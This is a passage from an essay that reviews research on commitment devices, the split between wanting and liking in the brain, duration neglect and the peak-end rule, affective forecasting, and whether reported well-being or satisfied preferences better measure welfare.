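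In *Why Don't Present-Biased Agents Make Commitments?*, Laibson (2015) included these considerations, along with naivety and the price of the device, in a numerical model of procrastination and found that the drawbacks of commitment often outweigh its perceived benefits. Carrera and colleagues add that when circumstances are unpredictable, a person who thinks she is more present-biased can find a penalty contract less attractive, because she expects to pay the penalty more often. The number of people who want commitment devices could therefore be higher or lower than the number who are in conflict with themselves.

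### Which self should decide?

Even a clear demand for commitment doesn't settle whether to favor a person's earlier or later preference. The woman with the feed would pay at eight in the evening to lock her phone, and at midnight she might pay to unlock it. Economists usually side with the earlier self and treat the later choice as a mistake, a practice Sadoff and colleagues call "simply tradition". Carrera and colleagues followed it when they estimated that the people who signed their gym contracts lost $8 to $19 each on average.

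In the gym example, the woman approves of Wednesday's visit on Sunday, Monday and Tuesday. She objects only on Wednesday, when the only thing that has changed is that the effort is now due. On Thursday, she would be glad to have gone. Because her objection appears only when the effort is due, it looks more like a distortion of her preferences than something she has learned about them.

But the planner's view is also distorted, because she doesn't have to make the effort while planning. The economist Thomas Schelling discussed a woman who asks her doctor beforehand to withhold anaesthetic during childbirth and then begs for it in labour. She may have wanted the birth to go a certain way, but she may only have imagined the pain that she now feels. Schelling doubted that any general rule could tell the doctor which request is authentic. Plans can also be worse than impulses. If a man promises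 to pay a colleague £100 whenever he leaves the office before nine in the evening, his wish to go home at six may be healthier than his plan to stay.

Buying a commitment device shows only what a person wanted when she bought it, so it does not settle which of her preferences should count either. The economist Robert Sugden questions whether we need to choose between them. A person can regard her plans and her changes of mind as equally her own, and on his view she has an interest in having more opportunities, whichever she takes. This fits the customer who likes deciding at the door. It fits the smoker less well, because he paid to lose an opportunity, though Sugden could answer that the chance to sign a commitment contract is itself an opportunity.

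Sadoff and colleagues estimated how much customers valued each food from their advance orders, and again from their choices at the door. For the typical customer who swapped, the swaps lowered utility by about 5% by the first measure and raised it by about as much by the second. To break the tie, the researchers made a third estimate from the foods each customer had treated the same way both times. By that measure, half of those who swapped had made themselves worse off. If this is roughly right, always favoring the advance order would be wrong about as often as it was right. The researchers also estimated that forcing everyone to keep to their advance order would harm 15% of people even by the values they showed when ordering, and 30% by the values they showed at the door.

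Hindsight might help, since a person looking back is neither planning nor tempted. In the Philippine savings experiment, 110 of the locked accounts reached their chosen date within the year, and the owners of 109 left the money where it was. They may have approved of the lock, but many of these accounts held only the $2 opening deposit and their owners may have forgotten them. The phone users' reports are more informative. Those with limits said they lost less sleep and came closer to their ideal screen time.

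Their limits also took the later self's wishes into account, because anyone who disliked a limit could remove it with a day's notice. Such a delay blocks only wishes that pass within a day. The case for blocking even those would be stronger if people got little pleasure from the things they briefly wanted so badly.

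## Can people want what they do not like?

People can want what they do not like, at least in some circumstances. The psychologists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson argue that one brain system makes us want a reward and another makes us enjoy it, so either can change without the other. Animal experiments support this fairly well, and so does evidence from people with addictions and people who take certain medicines for Parkinson's disease. These studies don't show how often wanting and liking differ in ordinary life.

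### Cue-driven wanting and considered desire

A man may want to visit Rome because he remembers an earlier trip and expects to enjoy another. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, calls this cognitive wanting, which is based on memories and on expectations about what an action will bring. The same man may feel a sudden urge for pizza as he walks past a restaurant. Berridge calls the motivation behind that urge incentive salience, or "wanting" in quotation marks. A cue such as a smell or a vivid mental picture usually triggers it, and it fades soon after the cue is gone.

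Incentive salience depends on dopamine, a chemical that some neurons use to signal others, but dopamine alone does not produce a constant urge. When researchers used amphetamine to keep dopamine high in rats' brains for an hour, the rats' motivation still surged when a cue for the reward appeared and faded within a minute or so after the cue disappeared.

The pull of a cue and a considered desire usually work together, as when the smell of food adds urgency to a plan to have lunch. They conflict when someone who has decided to give up smoking sees an open packet. Berridge uses "liking" for the pleasure of receiving a reward, and he thinks wanting and liking can both occur without the person noticing.

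### Reading pleasure from a rat's face

A researcher who measures how much a rat eats, or how hard it works for food, learns what the rat pursued but not how much it enjoyed the food. In 1978, Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren published the taste reactivity test, which avoids this limitation. Grill (2014), in *Ingestive Classics*, recalled that he and Norgren wanted to study animals that no longer approached or sampled food.

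In the test, a researcher drips a solution into a rat's mouth through an implanted tube, films its face and counts its reactions. Sugar makes rats stick out their tongues rhythmically and lick their paws, while bitter quinine makes them gape and shake their heads. Human babies react to sweet and bitter tastes in similar ways on the day they are born. The reactions are more than fixed reflexes, because a rat that has learned to associate a sweet taste with illness starts to gape at it. The test can't show what a rat consciously feels, and it covers only pleasure from taste.

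### Too little dopamine and too much

Many neuroscientists once believed that dopamine produced pleasure. Roy Wise proposed this because animals lost interest in food and other rewards when drugs blocked their dopamine. Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, tested the idea by destroying up to 99% of the dopamine in the parts of rats' brains most involved in reward. Such rats can still walk, chew and swallow, but they will starve with food in front of them unless someone feeds them.

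However, when the researchers dripped sugar into the rats' mouths, the rats showed as much pleasure in their faces as normal rats did. They also learned to dislike a sweet taste after taste-aversion training, so their reactions still depended on more than the simplest brain circuits. Diazepam, a sedative that makes food more palatable to rats, increased their signs of pleasure as usual. Wise later withdrew his hypothesis.

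*Hyperdopaminergic mutant mice have higher "wanting" but not "liking" for sweet rewards* (2003) describes the opposite experiment. A mutation gave mice 70% more dopamine in the gaps between neurons. They left the start of a runway sooner than normal mice, paused less and went more directly to a sweet reward at the end, but they showed no more signs of pleasure at the taste of sugar. In an earlier study by Berridge and Elliot Valenstein, electrical stimulation made rats eat eagerly, but their faces showed no extra pleasure and, if anything, more disgust.

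These results make it hard to maintain that dopamine causes the pleasure of taste, but they are less clear about what it does instead. *Putting desire on a budget* reviews evidence that changing an animal's dopamine does not alter which food it prefers when both are available without effort, but alters how much work it will do for the preferred food. On that account, the mice may have run faster because effort deterred them less, rather than because sugar attracted them more. Either way, their greater effort did not show that they enjoyed the sugar more.

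### Small areas that amplify pleasure

Berridge and his colleagues have found several "hedonic hotspots", small areas of the brain where certain drugs increase liking. Each is about a cubic millimetre in a rat. When researchers inject opioids or some other chemicals into a hotspot, they can double or triple a rat's signs of pleasure at a sweet taste, but dopamine cannot. The same injections just outside a hotspot often increase eating without increasing liking.

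Murata and Berridge (2026), in *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*, found another hotspot in the front inner part of the olfactory tubercle, a region that receives information about smells. In 13 rats, each of three drugs injected there increased facial expressions of pleasure at a weak sugar solution. The rats did not make these expressions before the sugar arrived, so the drugs seem to have amplified pleasure rather than triggered the movements directly. None of the drugs increased liking in 12 rats that received them further out, and an opioid slightly reduced it.

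The hotspots apparently have to act together. If researchers stimulate one and suppress another, the extra liking disappears, though the rat may still want more food. Berridge suggests that this fragility is one reason intense pleasures are rarer than intense desires. That is plausible but speculative, especially for people, since his estimate of a human hotspot's size, about a cubic centimetre, is only extrapolated from the size of the brain.

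### Is dopamine a learning signal?

Another influential theory treats dopamine as a signal that teaches the brain what to expect. The signal is the prediction error

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

where r is the reward an animal has just received, V is the future reward it expects in a given situation, and γ discounts later rewards. Let γ be 1 and suppose a light comes on before each drop of juice, which is worth 1. At first the animal expects nothing, so the juice produces an error of 1. Once it has learned what the light means, the juice produces an error of 1 − 1 = 0, and the unexpected light produces an error of 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. Recordings show that dopamine neurons often do shift their response from the reward to the cue in this way. But Berridge and Robinson would also expect them to respond to the cue, because the cue is what triggers wanting.

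To test the two theories against each other, Mike Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, taught 12 rats to dislike a metal lever. Whenever the lever appeared, the rats received a squirt of water about three times as salty as the sea. After at least 50 squirts, they turned away from the lever or pressed themselves against the opposite wall. The researchers then gave them drugs that made their bodies short of sodium, a condition the rats had never experienced.

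The next day the rats approached the lever as soon as it appeared, and sniffed and nibbled it. They had not yet tasted the salt in their new state, so all their experience of it was still unpleasant. If the lever's value came only from past rewards, they should have avoided it until they tasted the salt again. Robinson and Berridge instead calculate its value as

V = r + log κ + γV(next)

where r is what the rat has learned about the cue and κ represents its present bodily state. In the normal state κ is 1 and log κ is 0. If r is −2 and nothing further follows, the lever is worth −2. If a shortage of sodium raises κ to 50, the lever is worth −2 + 3.9 = 1.9, and the rat approaches it. The formula describes the reversal, but it does not explain why κ rose for the salt lever and not for another lever that signalled sugar, which the rats approached no more than before.

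The experiment rules out theories in which animals store only a record of past values, but not every learning theory, because the rats may have learned that the lever meant salt and combined that knowledge with their new need. The blog post *incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* points to an apparent conflict with other experiments, in which animals did not update the value of an action so readily. In some of these, rats that were short of sodium did not work harder for salt until they had tasted it again. Robinson and Berridge think their rats behaved differently because they had a distinctive cue in front of them. If so, a cue can make an animal want something before the animal updates the value of working for it.

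The salt lever is only an example of wanting without *previous* liking, though it is often taken as an example of wanting without any liking. Over 80% of the rats showed signs of pleasure at the lever itself, and they clearly liked the salt when they got it. A rat that seeks out pain is a better example of wanting without any liking. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes experiments in which researchers stimulated part of the amygdala whenever a rat encountered a rod that gave mild electric shocks. Normal rats avoided the rod after one or two shocks. The stimulated rats touched it repeatedly and climbed over a barrier to reach it, but showed no sign of enjoying the shocks.

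### Addiction

Terry Robinson and Berridge proposed their incentive-sensitization theory of addiction in 1993. Repeated drug use, especially in binges, makes some people's dopamine systems react more strongly to the drug and its cues, and this sensitivity can last for years. Since dopamine produces wanting but not liking, these people want the drug more even if it gives them no more pleasure than before. The theory concerns a vulnerable minority. According to their review, 25–40% of people who try heroin become addicted.

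The main rival theory is that people with addictions take drugs to escape the distress of withdrawal. Robinson and Berridge accept that many do, but point out that people often relapse months after their withdrawal symptoms have ended. Their theory explains this better, though they were reviewing it themselves and the withdrawal theory still has prominent supporters.

Critics have objected that many people with addictions enjoy their drugs as much as ever. Robinson and Berridge reply that liking need not fall, as long as wanting grows more than liking does. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed alcohol use disorder reported wanting alcohol more over time, while their liking for it stayed high. It would therefore have been wrong to infer from their growing desire that they were enjoying alcohol more.

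Other critics say that addiction is a series of choices, since people with addictions often respond to rewards and threats and can resist for a while. Robinson and Berridge agree that people can resist, but deny that this makes the choices ordinary. Someone with a 99% chance of resisting each urge, independent of the others, has only a 37% chance of resisting 100 in a row (0.99¹⁰⁰).

### What people report

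People can rate wanting and liking separately, which rats can't. According to Berridge, drugs and diets that reduce dopamine have lowered people's ratings of how much they want more food, cocaine or heroin, but not of how much they like them. Unmedicated Parkinson's patients, who are short of dopamine, rate sweets and milkshakes as highly as other people do, even when they show little interest in getting them. Someone who never seeks out a pleasure may therefore still enjoy it, so we should be careful about inferring dislike from the choices people don't make.

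Some Parkinson's patients who take drugs that directly stimulate dopamine receptors develop powerful urges to gamble, shop, binge on food or seek sex. Berridge put the share at 15% or more in 2018, while the 2024 review cites a figure of up to 45%. The urges typically decline when doctors reduce the dose, which suggests that the medicine causes them. Some patients also take far more of their medicine than prescribed, though they don't necessarily like it more than other patients do.

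In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for saline or another for a dose of cocaine too low to feel. They said that both buttons gave them a placebo and that they had tried them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. Their choices revealed a consistent preference for cocaine that they did not report wanting or notice getting.

Brain scans of healthy people provide weaker evidence for the distinction between wanting and liking. The 2026 study *What a stimulus predicts, not what it depicts, determines striatal reward signals* found that one brain region responded most to cues for juice that people went on to accept, and another responded most to the juice itself. The researchers did not ask people how much they enjoyed the juice, so they could only infer that the second region's response reflected liking.

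### The pleasure of music

The best evidence against a clean split between wanting and liking comes from music. Ferreri, Mas-Herrero and colleagues (2019), in *Dopamine modulates the reward experiences elicited by music*, gave each participant levodopa (which raises dopamine), risperidone (which blocks its effects) and a placebo in three separate sessions. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which one the participant was taking in each session. Compared with the placebo, levodopa increased participants' pleasure in the music and their motivation for it, and risperidone reduced both.

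Ferreri's result is difficult to reconcile with the claim that dopamine never causes pleasure. Much of the enjoyment of a song may lie in anticipating what comes next, which would make wanting and liking harder to separate than they are for a mouthful of sugar. Dopamine may also affect musical pleasure indirectly, through other chemicals. *Pleasurable music activates cerebral µ-opioid receptors* found that enjoyable music engages the brain's opioid system, including in regions thought to contain hedonic hotspots. Ferreri's experiment doesn't directly support either explanation, and the safest conclusion is that the split between wanting and liking holds better for food and drugs than for pleasures in general.

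Even for food, dopamine activity can follow how good something tastes. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, rats' dopamine neurons became less active than usual when the animals tasted salt while they had enough sodium. When the rats were short of sodium, the same neurons responded to salt more strongly than they had to sugar. Dopamine may be responding to pleasure here rather than causing it, but a researcher could not tell which from the recordings alone.

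### From the laboratory to ordinary choices

The experiments show that repeated choice does not prove enjoyment, but not that people usually dislike what they keep choosing. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, a 2025 review, treats it as normal for people to want things according to how rewarding they are, and notes that many of the exceptions involve addiction or artificial interference with dopamine. A gap between wanting and liking may be common with tempting food, though it is much milder than in the rats that returned to an electrified rod. *The Endogenous Opioid System in Compulsive Eating*, a 2026 review, argues that cues can make people eat more without a matching increase in enjoyment.

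Wanting something without enjoying it is not always a mistake. A man who sits up all night with his dying father may get no pleasure from it, but on reflection he still wants to be there. A choice is much weaker evidence of what someone values when a cue prompted it and the person neither enjoys what they chose nor wants it on reflection.

The woman with the social media feed is somewhere in between. Each new video is a cue, and she had decided in advance to stop after thirty minutes, but some of the videos make her laugh. To find out whether she has come to want the videos more than she likes them, someone would have to ask her several times during the evening how much she is enjoying the feed and how much she wants to continue. If her enjoyment fell while her urge to continue stayed strong, that would suggest a gap between wanting and liking. But she might also keep scrolling because she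 wrongly expects the next video to be funnier than the last.

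## Do people choose what they will enjoy?

People often choose what they will enjoy, but their memories and forecasts can mislead them. They pay little attention to how long a past experience lasted, and they tend to exaggerate how much a single future event will change their general mood. They also choose some things for reasons other than enjoyment, such as duty or achievement.

### Four kinds of utility

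When the philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote about utility in 1789, he meant pleasure and pain. Economists now use the word for the weight an option carries in someone's choices. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, argued that we need both meanings, and that Bentham's also depends on when a person judges the experience. For a woman who goes on holiday, the kinds of utility look like this:

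| Kind of utility | Meaning | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Decision utility | The weight the holiday carries in her choice | She books it, or pays a certain price for it |
| Experienced utility | The pleasure or displeasure of living through it | Her ratings of how she feels at the time |
| Remembered utility | Her later judgment of the whole holiday | Her answer when a friend asks how it was |
| Predicted utility | Her belief about how much she will enjoy it | What she expects before she leaves |

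A person's choice is good evidence of enjoyment only if they want to enjoy themselves and can tell in advance what they will enjoy. Kahneman and his co-authors illustrated this with a man who has severe amnesia and two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. He gasps and pulls back his hand, but by the next morning he has forgotten, so he is equally willing to use either toaster. Someone who saw only his choices would conclude that he didn't mind the shocks.

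### Adding up moments

To compare a long experience with a short one, we need a way to combine its moments. Kahneman and colleagues derived one from three main assumptions. Adding a stretch of time that feels neither good nor bad leaves the total unchanged. Making any moment better never lowers the total. Replacing one part of an experience with a part that is better overall makes the whole experience better. If u(t) is how good or bad the person feels at time t, these assumptions imply that we should rank experiences by

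total utility = ∫ v(u(t)) dt

The function v converts ratings into amounts that we can add, since a pain rated 8 may be more than twice as bad as one rated 4. If equal steps on the rating scale already represent equal differences in feeling, v is unnecessary, and total utility is the area under the curve of ratings.

Under this rule, an hour of a given feeling counts the same whenever it occurs. Earlier events can still matter by changing how later ones feel. A long walk is less pleasant after a morning of tennis than after a morning at a desk, and the walker's ratings will already reflect her tiredness. Someone might also think that a day which keeps improving is better than the same moments in reverse, even if each moment feels the same in either order. That objection is harder to answer, and the third assumption simply rules it out.

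The case for adding is strongest for pain. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) gave the example of painful daily injections, where the difference between having nine and having seven is the pain of two injections. In an earlier study, Carol Varey and Kahneman showed people discomfort ratings that someone had supposedly made every five minutes during an unpleasant experience. Two of the series were:

| Ratings | Sum | Average of worst and last |
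|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 8 | 15 | 8 |
| 2, 5, 8, 4 | 19 | 6 |

The second episode contained everything in the first plus five more minutes of discomfort, but people judged it much less unpleasant. Across all the series, the average of the worst and last ratings accounted for 94% of the variation in their judgments, and the length of the episode accounted for only another 3%.

### Cold water

People tend to judge an experience by its most intense moment and its last (the peak-end rule) and to ignore its length (duration neglect). Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, tested whether these tendencies would lead people to choose more pain for themselves.

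Thirty-two male students put one hand in painfully cold water (14°C) for 60 seconds. In another trial, they put the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds and then kept it there for 30 more, while the experimenter secretly warmed the water to about 15°C, which was still unpleasant. The students then chose which trial to repeat, and 22 of them (69%) chose the longer one, even though the shorter one would have caused them less pain.

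The choice depended on whether the ending felt better. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell clearly during the last 30 seconds, 17 chose the longer trial, compared with only five of the other 11. In a second experiment, people did not rate their pain during the trials, and 24 of 37 still chose the longer one, so the rating task did not cause the effect. Most students could say correctly which trial had lasted longer, but they did not use this knowledge when they chose.

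### Colonoscopies

Redelmeier and Kahneman found a similar pattern in a Toronto hospital in 1996. Patients rated their pain every minute during a colonoscopy and rated the total pain afterwards. The average of the worst and final ratings during the procedure had a correlation of 0.67 with the ratings of total pain. The procedures lasted from 4 to 69 minutes, but their length had a correlation of only 0.03 with the ratings of total pain.

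In *Memories of colonoscopy*, Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) then tried to improve patients' memories of the procedure in a randomised trial with 682 people. For half of them, doctors left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. The patients did not know which group they were in.

| Outcome | Usual procedure | Extended procedure |
|---|---|---|
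| Pain in the last three minutes (0–10) | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Discomfort remembered afterwards (0–10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Ranked it the worst of eight unpleasant experiences | 14.0% | 8.3% |
| Returned for another colonoscopy (median follow-up 5.3 years) | 48% | 53% |

The gentler ending improved patients' memories a little. The difference in return rates could easily be due to chance and became significant only after the researchers adjusted for each patient's history, reason for the examination and results. The trial is also weaker evidence than the cold-water experiment that people prefer more pain, because both groups suffered about the same total pain. The extended procedures lasted only about a minute longer on average and were slightly less painful per minute.

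### Peaks and ends, or averages?

The 2003 trial also raises doubts about the peak-end rule. Remembered discomfort correlated more strongly with the average pain over the whole procedure (0.56) than with the worst pain (0.44) or the final pain (0.33). *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022), a meta-analysis of 174 results, similarly found that the peak and end of an experience predicted later judgments about as well as the overall average did, while its length had almost no effect.

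Someone who judges an episode by the average of all its moments also neglects duration. In Varey and Kahneman's example, the average discomfort rating is 5 for the shorter episode and 4.75 for the longer one, so averaging also makes the longer episode seem better. The evidence that people neglect duration is therefore stronger than the evidence that they rely on peaks and ends in particular.

Peaks and ends seem to matter less in daily life than in the laboratory. Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025), in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, asked 1,889 people in Germany and Poland to rate their happiness several times a day for four weeks, and then to rate their happiness in general. The average of the daily ratings predicted the general rating best (standardised weight 0.52), while the happiest moment and the last moment each added a little (0.13 and 0.14). When the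 researchers instead asked people to estimate their own average rating, neither moment had a significant effect. People may therefore remember their happiness more accurately than the laboratory studies suggest, if they are asked for an average.

### Predicting one's own feelings

People also have to predict how they will feel in situations they have never experienced. According to the Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting*, they are very good at predicting whether an event will feel good or bad, but less good at predicting how strongly it will affect them. Daniel Gilbert, Timothy Wilson and their colleagues found that people expected a break-up, a decision about tenure or a football result to affect their happiness more than it did. Psychologists call this the impact bias.

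People overestimate how much an event will affect their happiness partly because they think too much about the event and too little about everything else that will be happening. In a study Wilson and his colleagues published in 2000, college football fans overestimated how much they would think about a game afterwards, which helped explain why they overestimated its effect on their happiness. The error shrank but did not disappear when they first considered what else would be on their minds. People also fail to foresee how quickly they will come to terms with an event.

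Kahneman and Sugden (2005) describe a broader "focusing illusion", in which people exaggerate the importance of whatever currently has their attention. A man who is thinking of moving somewhere sunny imagines the weather, but once he lives there he will mostly think about work, family and traffic. Similarly, a survey about a proposed park makes people think about the park much more than they would if it were built. Kahneman and Sugden suggest that governments could avoid such errors by measuring people's experiences instead of asking for their preferences.

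Projection bias is the tendency to expect one's future tastes to be too much like one's present ones. Economists model it as a weighted average:

predicted utility = (1 − α) × utility in the future state + α × utility in the present state

If α is 0, the person predicts perfectly, and if α is 1, she assumes that her tastes will not change. Suppose a hungry woman is buying a cake for tomorrow evening, when she will be full. The cake would be worth 10 to her now but only 2 then. If α is 0.5, she expects it to be worth 6, so she will buy it even if the money could bring her something worth 4.

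Projection bias may also explain the change of mind in Schelling's childbirth example. Kahneman and colleagues describe two experiments in which people could not predict how their liking for ice cream, yogurt or music would change over a week of eating or hearing it every day. The experiments do not show that people erred towards their present tastes, as they would under projection bias.

### Are the forecasts wrong, or the questions?

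In a typical forecasting study, researchers ask people to imagine an event and predict how happy they will be in general some time after it. The researchers later ask them how happy they are in general, without mentioning the event. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) argued in *Accuracy and Artifact* that people misread the first question as asking how they will feel about the event, because they have just imagined it.

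Feelings about an event can be very different from general mood. In one study that Levine and colleagues cite, people's diaries showed no change in everyday emotions between the months before and after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Yet the same people reported intense anxiety, sadness and anger when researchers asked them about the attacks.

Three weeks before the 2008 American presidential election, Levine and colleagues asked students to predict either how happy they would be in general if a given candidate won, or how happy they would be about the result. After the election, they asked the students how happy they were, either in general or about the result. They ran a similar study with exam grades. The students accurately predicted their feelings about these events, and overestimated only when both questions were about their feelings in general. Most had misread the general question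 as one about the event, and clearer wording reduced the error.

In *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013), Wilson and Gilbert replied that Levine and colleagues had left contrary studies out of their accompanying meta-analysis and miscoded others. In seven studies where people had reported their feelings about an event immediately, Levine and colleagues had found no overestimation (an effect of −0.01 standard deviations), but Wilson and Gilbert recalculated the effect as 0.50. The two teams' estimates differed greatly for four of the seven studies, so neither figure is very reliable.

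Wilson and Gilbert also pointed out that people had overestimated their feelings even in studies that asked about them only minutes after an event. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013), in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, answered with a new experiment. One group read a summary of an article about a child's death and predicted how bad they would feel after reading the whole article. Three other groups read the article and rated their feelings on a nine-point scale at different times:

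| Group | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Predicted | 4.92 |
| Felt immediately after reading | 4.33 |
| Felt after two questions about how well written and absorbing the article was | 3.41 |
| Felt after a neutral two-minute video | 2.93 |

The difference between the first two ratings was not statistically significant, though with about 90 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest overestimate. The later ratings show that the feeling faded quickly. People seem to predict their immediate reactions fairly well, but not how soon they will be thinking about something else.

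How much this matters depends on the choice. Someone deciding whether to go to a concert mainly needs to know how she will feel while she is there. If she is buying a house for its view, she needs to know how often she will notice the view after the first month, and her forecast of that is more likely to be wrong.

### Mistakes and other aims

People may choose something they enjoy less because they misremember or mispredict how enjoyable it will be, or because they care about something other than enjoyment. Kahneman and colleagues concluded that the students who chose the longer cold-water trial had made a mistake. None of the students mentioned any advantage of the extra 30 seconds, and the researchers doubted that anyone would have kept a hand in the water if offered a towel after the first 60 seconds. The best evidence of a mistake comes from unpublished experiments, in which people who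 compared descriptions of a long and a short trial side by side almost always chose the short one.

Suppose a marathon runner expects a race to hurt, rates it as painful at every mile, remembers it as painful and signs up again. She predicted and remembered her feelings correctly, so she presumably values something besides enjoyment, such as finishing the race or keeping a promise to run it for charity. Her choice would be weaker evidence of this if she had expected to enjoy the race or had forgotten the pain.

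Researchers could therefore ask people what they expect to feel as well as what they choose. A man who takes the job he expects to enjoy less must care about something else, such as the salary or the good he can do. If he takes the job he expects to enjoy more, ratings from people already in each job would help show whether he was right. Researchers could also show people their own earlier ratings and let them choose again. The runner would probably still enter the race, but many of the cold-water students might switch.

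Repeating a choice is a less reliable test, even though economists sometimes trust choices more when people have long experience. In another of Kahneman's experiments, people chose between an unpleasant noise and the same noise followed by a few seconds at a lower volume. They tended to prefer the longer noise, and this did not change over ten decisions, because they could learn only from their memories, which were the source of the error.

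Memories can also be a good reason for a choice. Someone might put up with an uncomfortable trek because she will enjoy talking about it for years. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin would include those later conversations in the total utility of the trek, so she may be maximising her enjoyment. Researchers could ask whether she would still go if she knew she would forget the trip. Her answer would be hypothetical, but if she said no, the memory was probably much of what she wanted.

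It is harder to say what a doctor should do. *More pain or less?* (Broome, 1996) considers whether doctors should prolong a patient's pain with a milder ending if this would make the patient judge the whole episode less bad. Few patients would agree to this in advance, but Kahneman and colleagues expected most patients who had experienced both versions to choose the longer one. We normally give more weight to choices people make from experience, but here the experience misleads them. The case for a gentler ending is stronger if it brings patients back for an examination that could save their lives.

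In *End Effects of Rated Life Quality*, Diener, Wirtz and Oishi found that people rated a wonderful life that ended abruptly as better than the same life with some mildly pleasant years added. The raters may have neglected duration, or they may think that a life should end at its best. Asking them to compare the two lives directly, and to say which they would want for themselves, would help separate these explanations.

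The same problem affects what the woman with the social media feed says about her evenings. If she neglects duration, she may remember three hours of scrolling as no better or worse than thirty minutes.

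## Is reported well-being better evidence than satisfied preferences?

Reports of well-being are usually better evidence of how a person's life feels to her, while informed choices are better evidence of what she wants from it. The two mostly agree, but when they don't, the choice isn't necessarily a mistake, because people knowingly give up some happiness for money, status, a sense of purpose or their families. Which evidence should count for more depends partly on what welfare is, and philosophers have three main answers.

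### Three theories of welfare

According to the preference-satisfaction theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she prefers. Much of welfare economics relies on this theory because it lets economists measure welfare by what people choose or would pay. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave a well-known counterexample in 1984. You meet a stranger with a serious illness and strongly want him to be cured. Years later he recovers, but you never hear about it. Your life is no better, even though your preference was satisfied.

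Defenders can reply that only preferences about one's own life count. That excludes your wish for the stranger to be cured, but the line is hard to draw. A mother's hope that her son will flourish after her death is about him, yet she may think his flourishing bears on how well her own life went. Another version of the theory, which *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* supports, counts only the preferences people would have if they were informed. This excludes someone's desire for a medicine that will in fact harm her, but not your wish for the stranger, since you could know everything about his illness and want him cured just as much.

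Hedonists believe that welfare consists of pleasure and the absence of pain. They can agree that a cure you never hear about does you no good, because it changes none of your experiences. But Robert Nozick raised a difficulty for them in a thought experiment published in 1974. He imagined a machine that would give you any experiences you liked for the rest of your life, and you would believe they were real. Many people say they would refuse to plug in. They may simply distrust the machine or dislike drastic change, which is a reason to discount their refusal. But most people would also prefer a faithful spouse to an unfaithful one who never gets caught, and distrust of a machine can't explain that preference.

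On the life-satisfaction view, a person's life goes well if she judges it favourably as a whole. This fits the marathon runner, whose races hurt but are part of a life she is pleased with. But a person's judgment of her life depends on what she compares it with. A man might be dissatisfied on Monday, after dinner with his richer brother, and satisfied on Tuesday, after the funeral of a friend his own age. Little else in his life has changed, so it seems odd that his welfare would rise so much overnight. People can also be content with very little because they have never had more.

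### Preferences as evidence

*Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics* (Hausman and McPherson, 2009) argues that economists can use preferences as evidence of well-being without accepting the theory that well-being is the satisfaction of preferences. People's preferences are not always self-interested, and false beliefs can lead even self-interested people to prefer what is worse for them. So getting what one prefers cannot be the same thing as being better off.

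People's preferences are weaker evidence of what benefits them in some circumstances that Beshears and colleagues listed, such as when a decision is complex or unfamiliar. In *Why Satisfy Preferences?* (2012), Hausman concluded that governments have little reason to satisfy preferences that are poor evidence of what benefits people.

This seems right, but to find out when preferences are good evidence of welfare, we need some other sign of welfare to compare them with. Doctors trust thermometers because they have compared the readings with other signs of illness. For preferences, the obvious comparison is with what people report about their own lives, provided those reports are reliable.

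### How researchers measure well-being

Surveys of subjective well-being ask about three main things:

| Subject | Typical question |
|---|---|
| Feelings | Did you feel happy for much of the past week? |
| Life satisfaction | How satisfied are you with your life as a whole, or where does it stand on a ladder from the worst possible life to the best? |
| Purpose | How worthwhile do the things you do seem? |

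Researchers can also measure feelings several times a day, as in the studies of momentary happiness described earlier. Questions about feelings are closest to what hedonists care about, and questions about satisfaction with life are closest to the life-satisfaction view. Questions about purpose don't fit either theory neatly, since someone can find her work worthwhile without enjoying it.

In a 2008 study, Alan Krueger and David Schkade asked 229 women the same questions about their feelings and life satisfaction twice, two weeks apart. The two sets of answers had a correlation of about 0.5 to 0.7 for both topics, lower than economists usually find for income or education. If the women's lives had changed little in two weeks, a correlation of 0.6 would mean that about 40% of the variation in their answers was noise. This kind of noise averages out in large groups, so the questions are much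 better for comparing two groups of a thousand people than for judging whether one woman should change jobs.

### Sleep, money and careers

Economists who use well-being data to study what people want often assume that people choose whatever they expect will give them the most well-being. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues tested this assumption in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (2012). Their 2,699 participants were patients in a Denver waiting room, a national telephone sample and students at Cornell University. One scenario compared a job that paid $80,000 and allowed 7.5 hours of sleep with a job that paid $140,000 and allowed six hours. Most participants answered both which job they would choose and which would make them happier or more satisfied.

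Across all the scenarios, the two answers matched 83% of the time. The mismatches mostly went in one direction, as these results from Cornell show (they leave out students who expected to be equally happy either way):

| First option or second option | Happier with first, would choose second | Happier with second, would choose first |
|---|---|---|
| Apple or orange | 3% | 2% |
| Visit family or save the airfare | 12% | 5% |
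| More sleep or more pay | 23% | 1% |
| More sociable college or more selective one | 22% | 3% |
| Interesting career or practical one | 35% | 3% |

In all seven scenarios that involved money, people favoured the money more when they chose than when they predicted their well-being. If the mismatches came only from careless answers, they should have been about as common in both directions, as they were for the fruit.

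The students also compared the options on 11 other aspects of life. Expected happiness alone explained 38% of the variation in their choices, and adding the other 11 aspects raised this only to 41%. Of these, a sense of purpose mattered most, followed by control over one's life, the happiness of one's family and social status. In the career scenario, expected happiness explained less of the variation (24%) and the other aspects added more, raising the figure to 37%.

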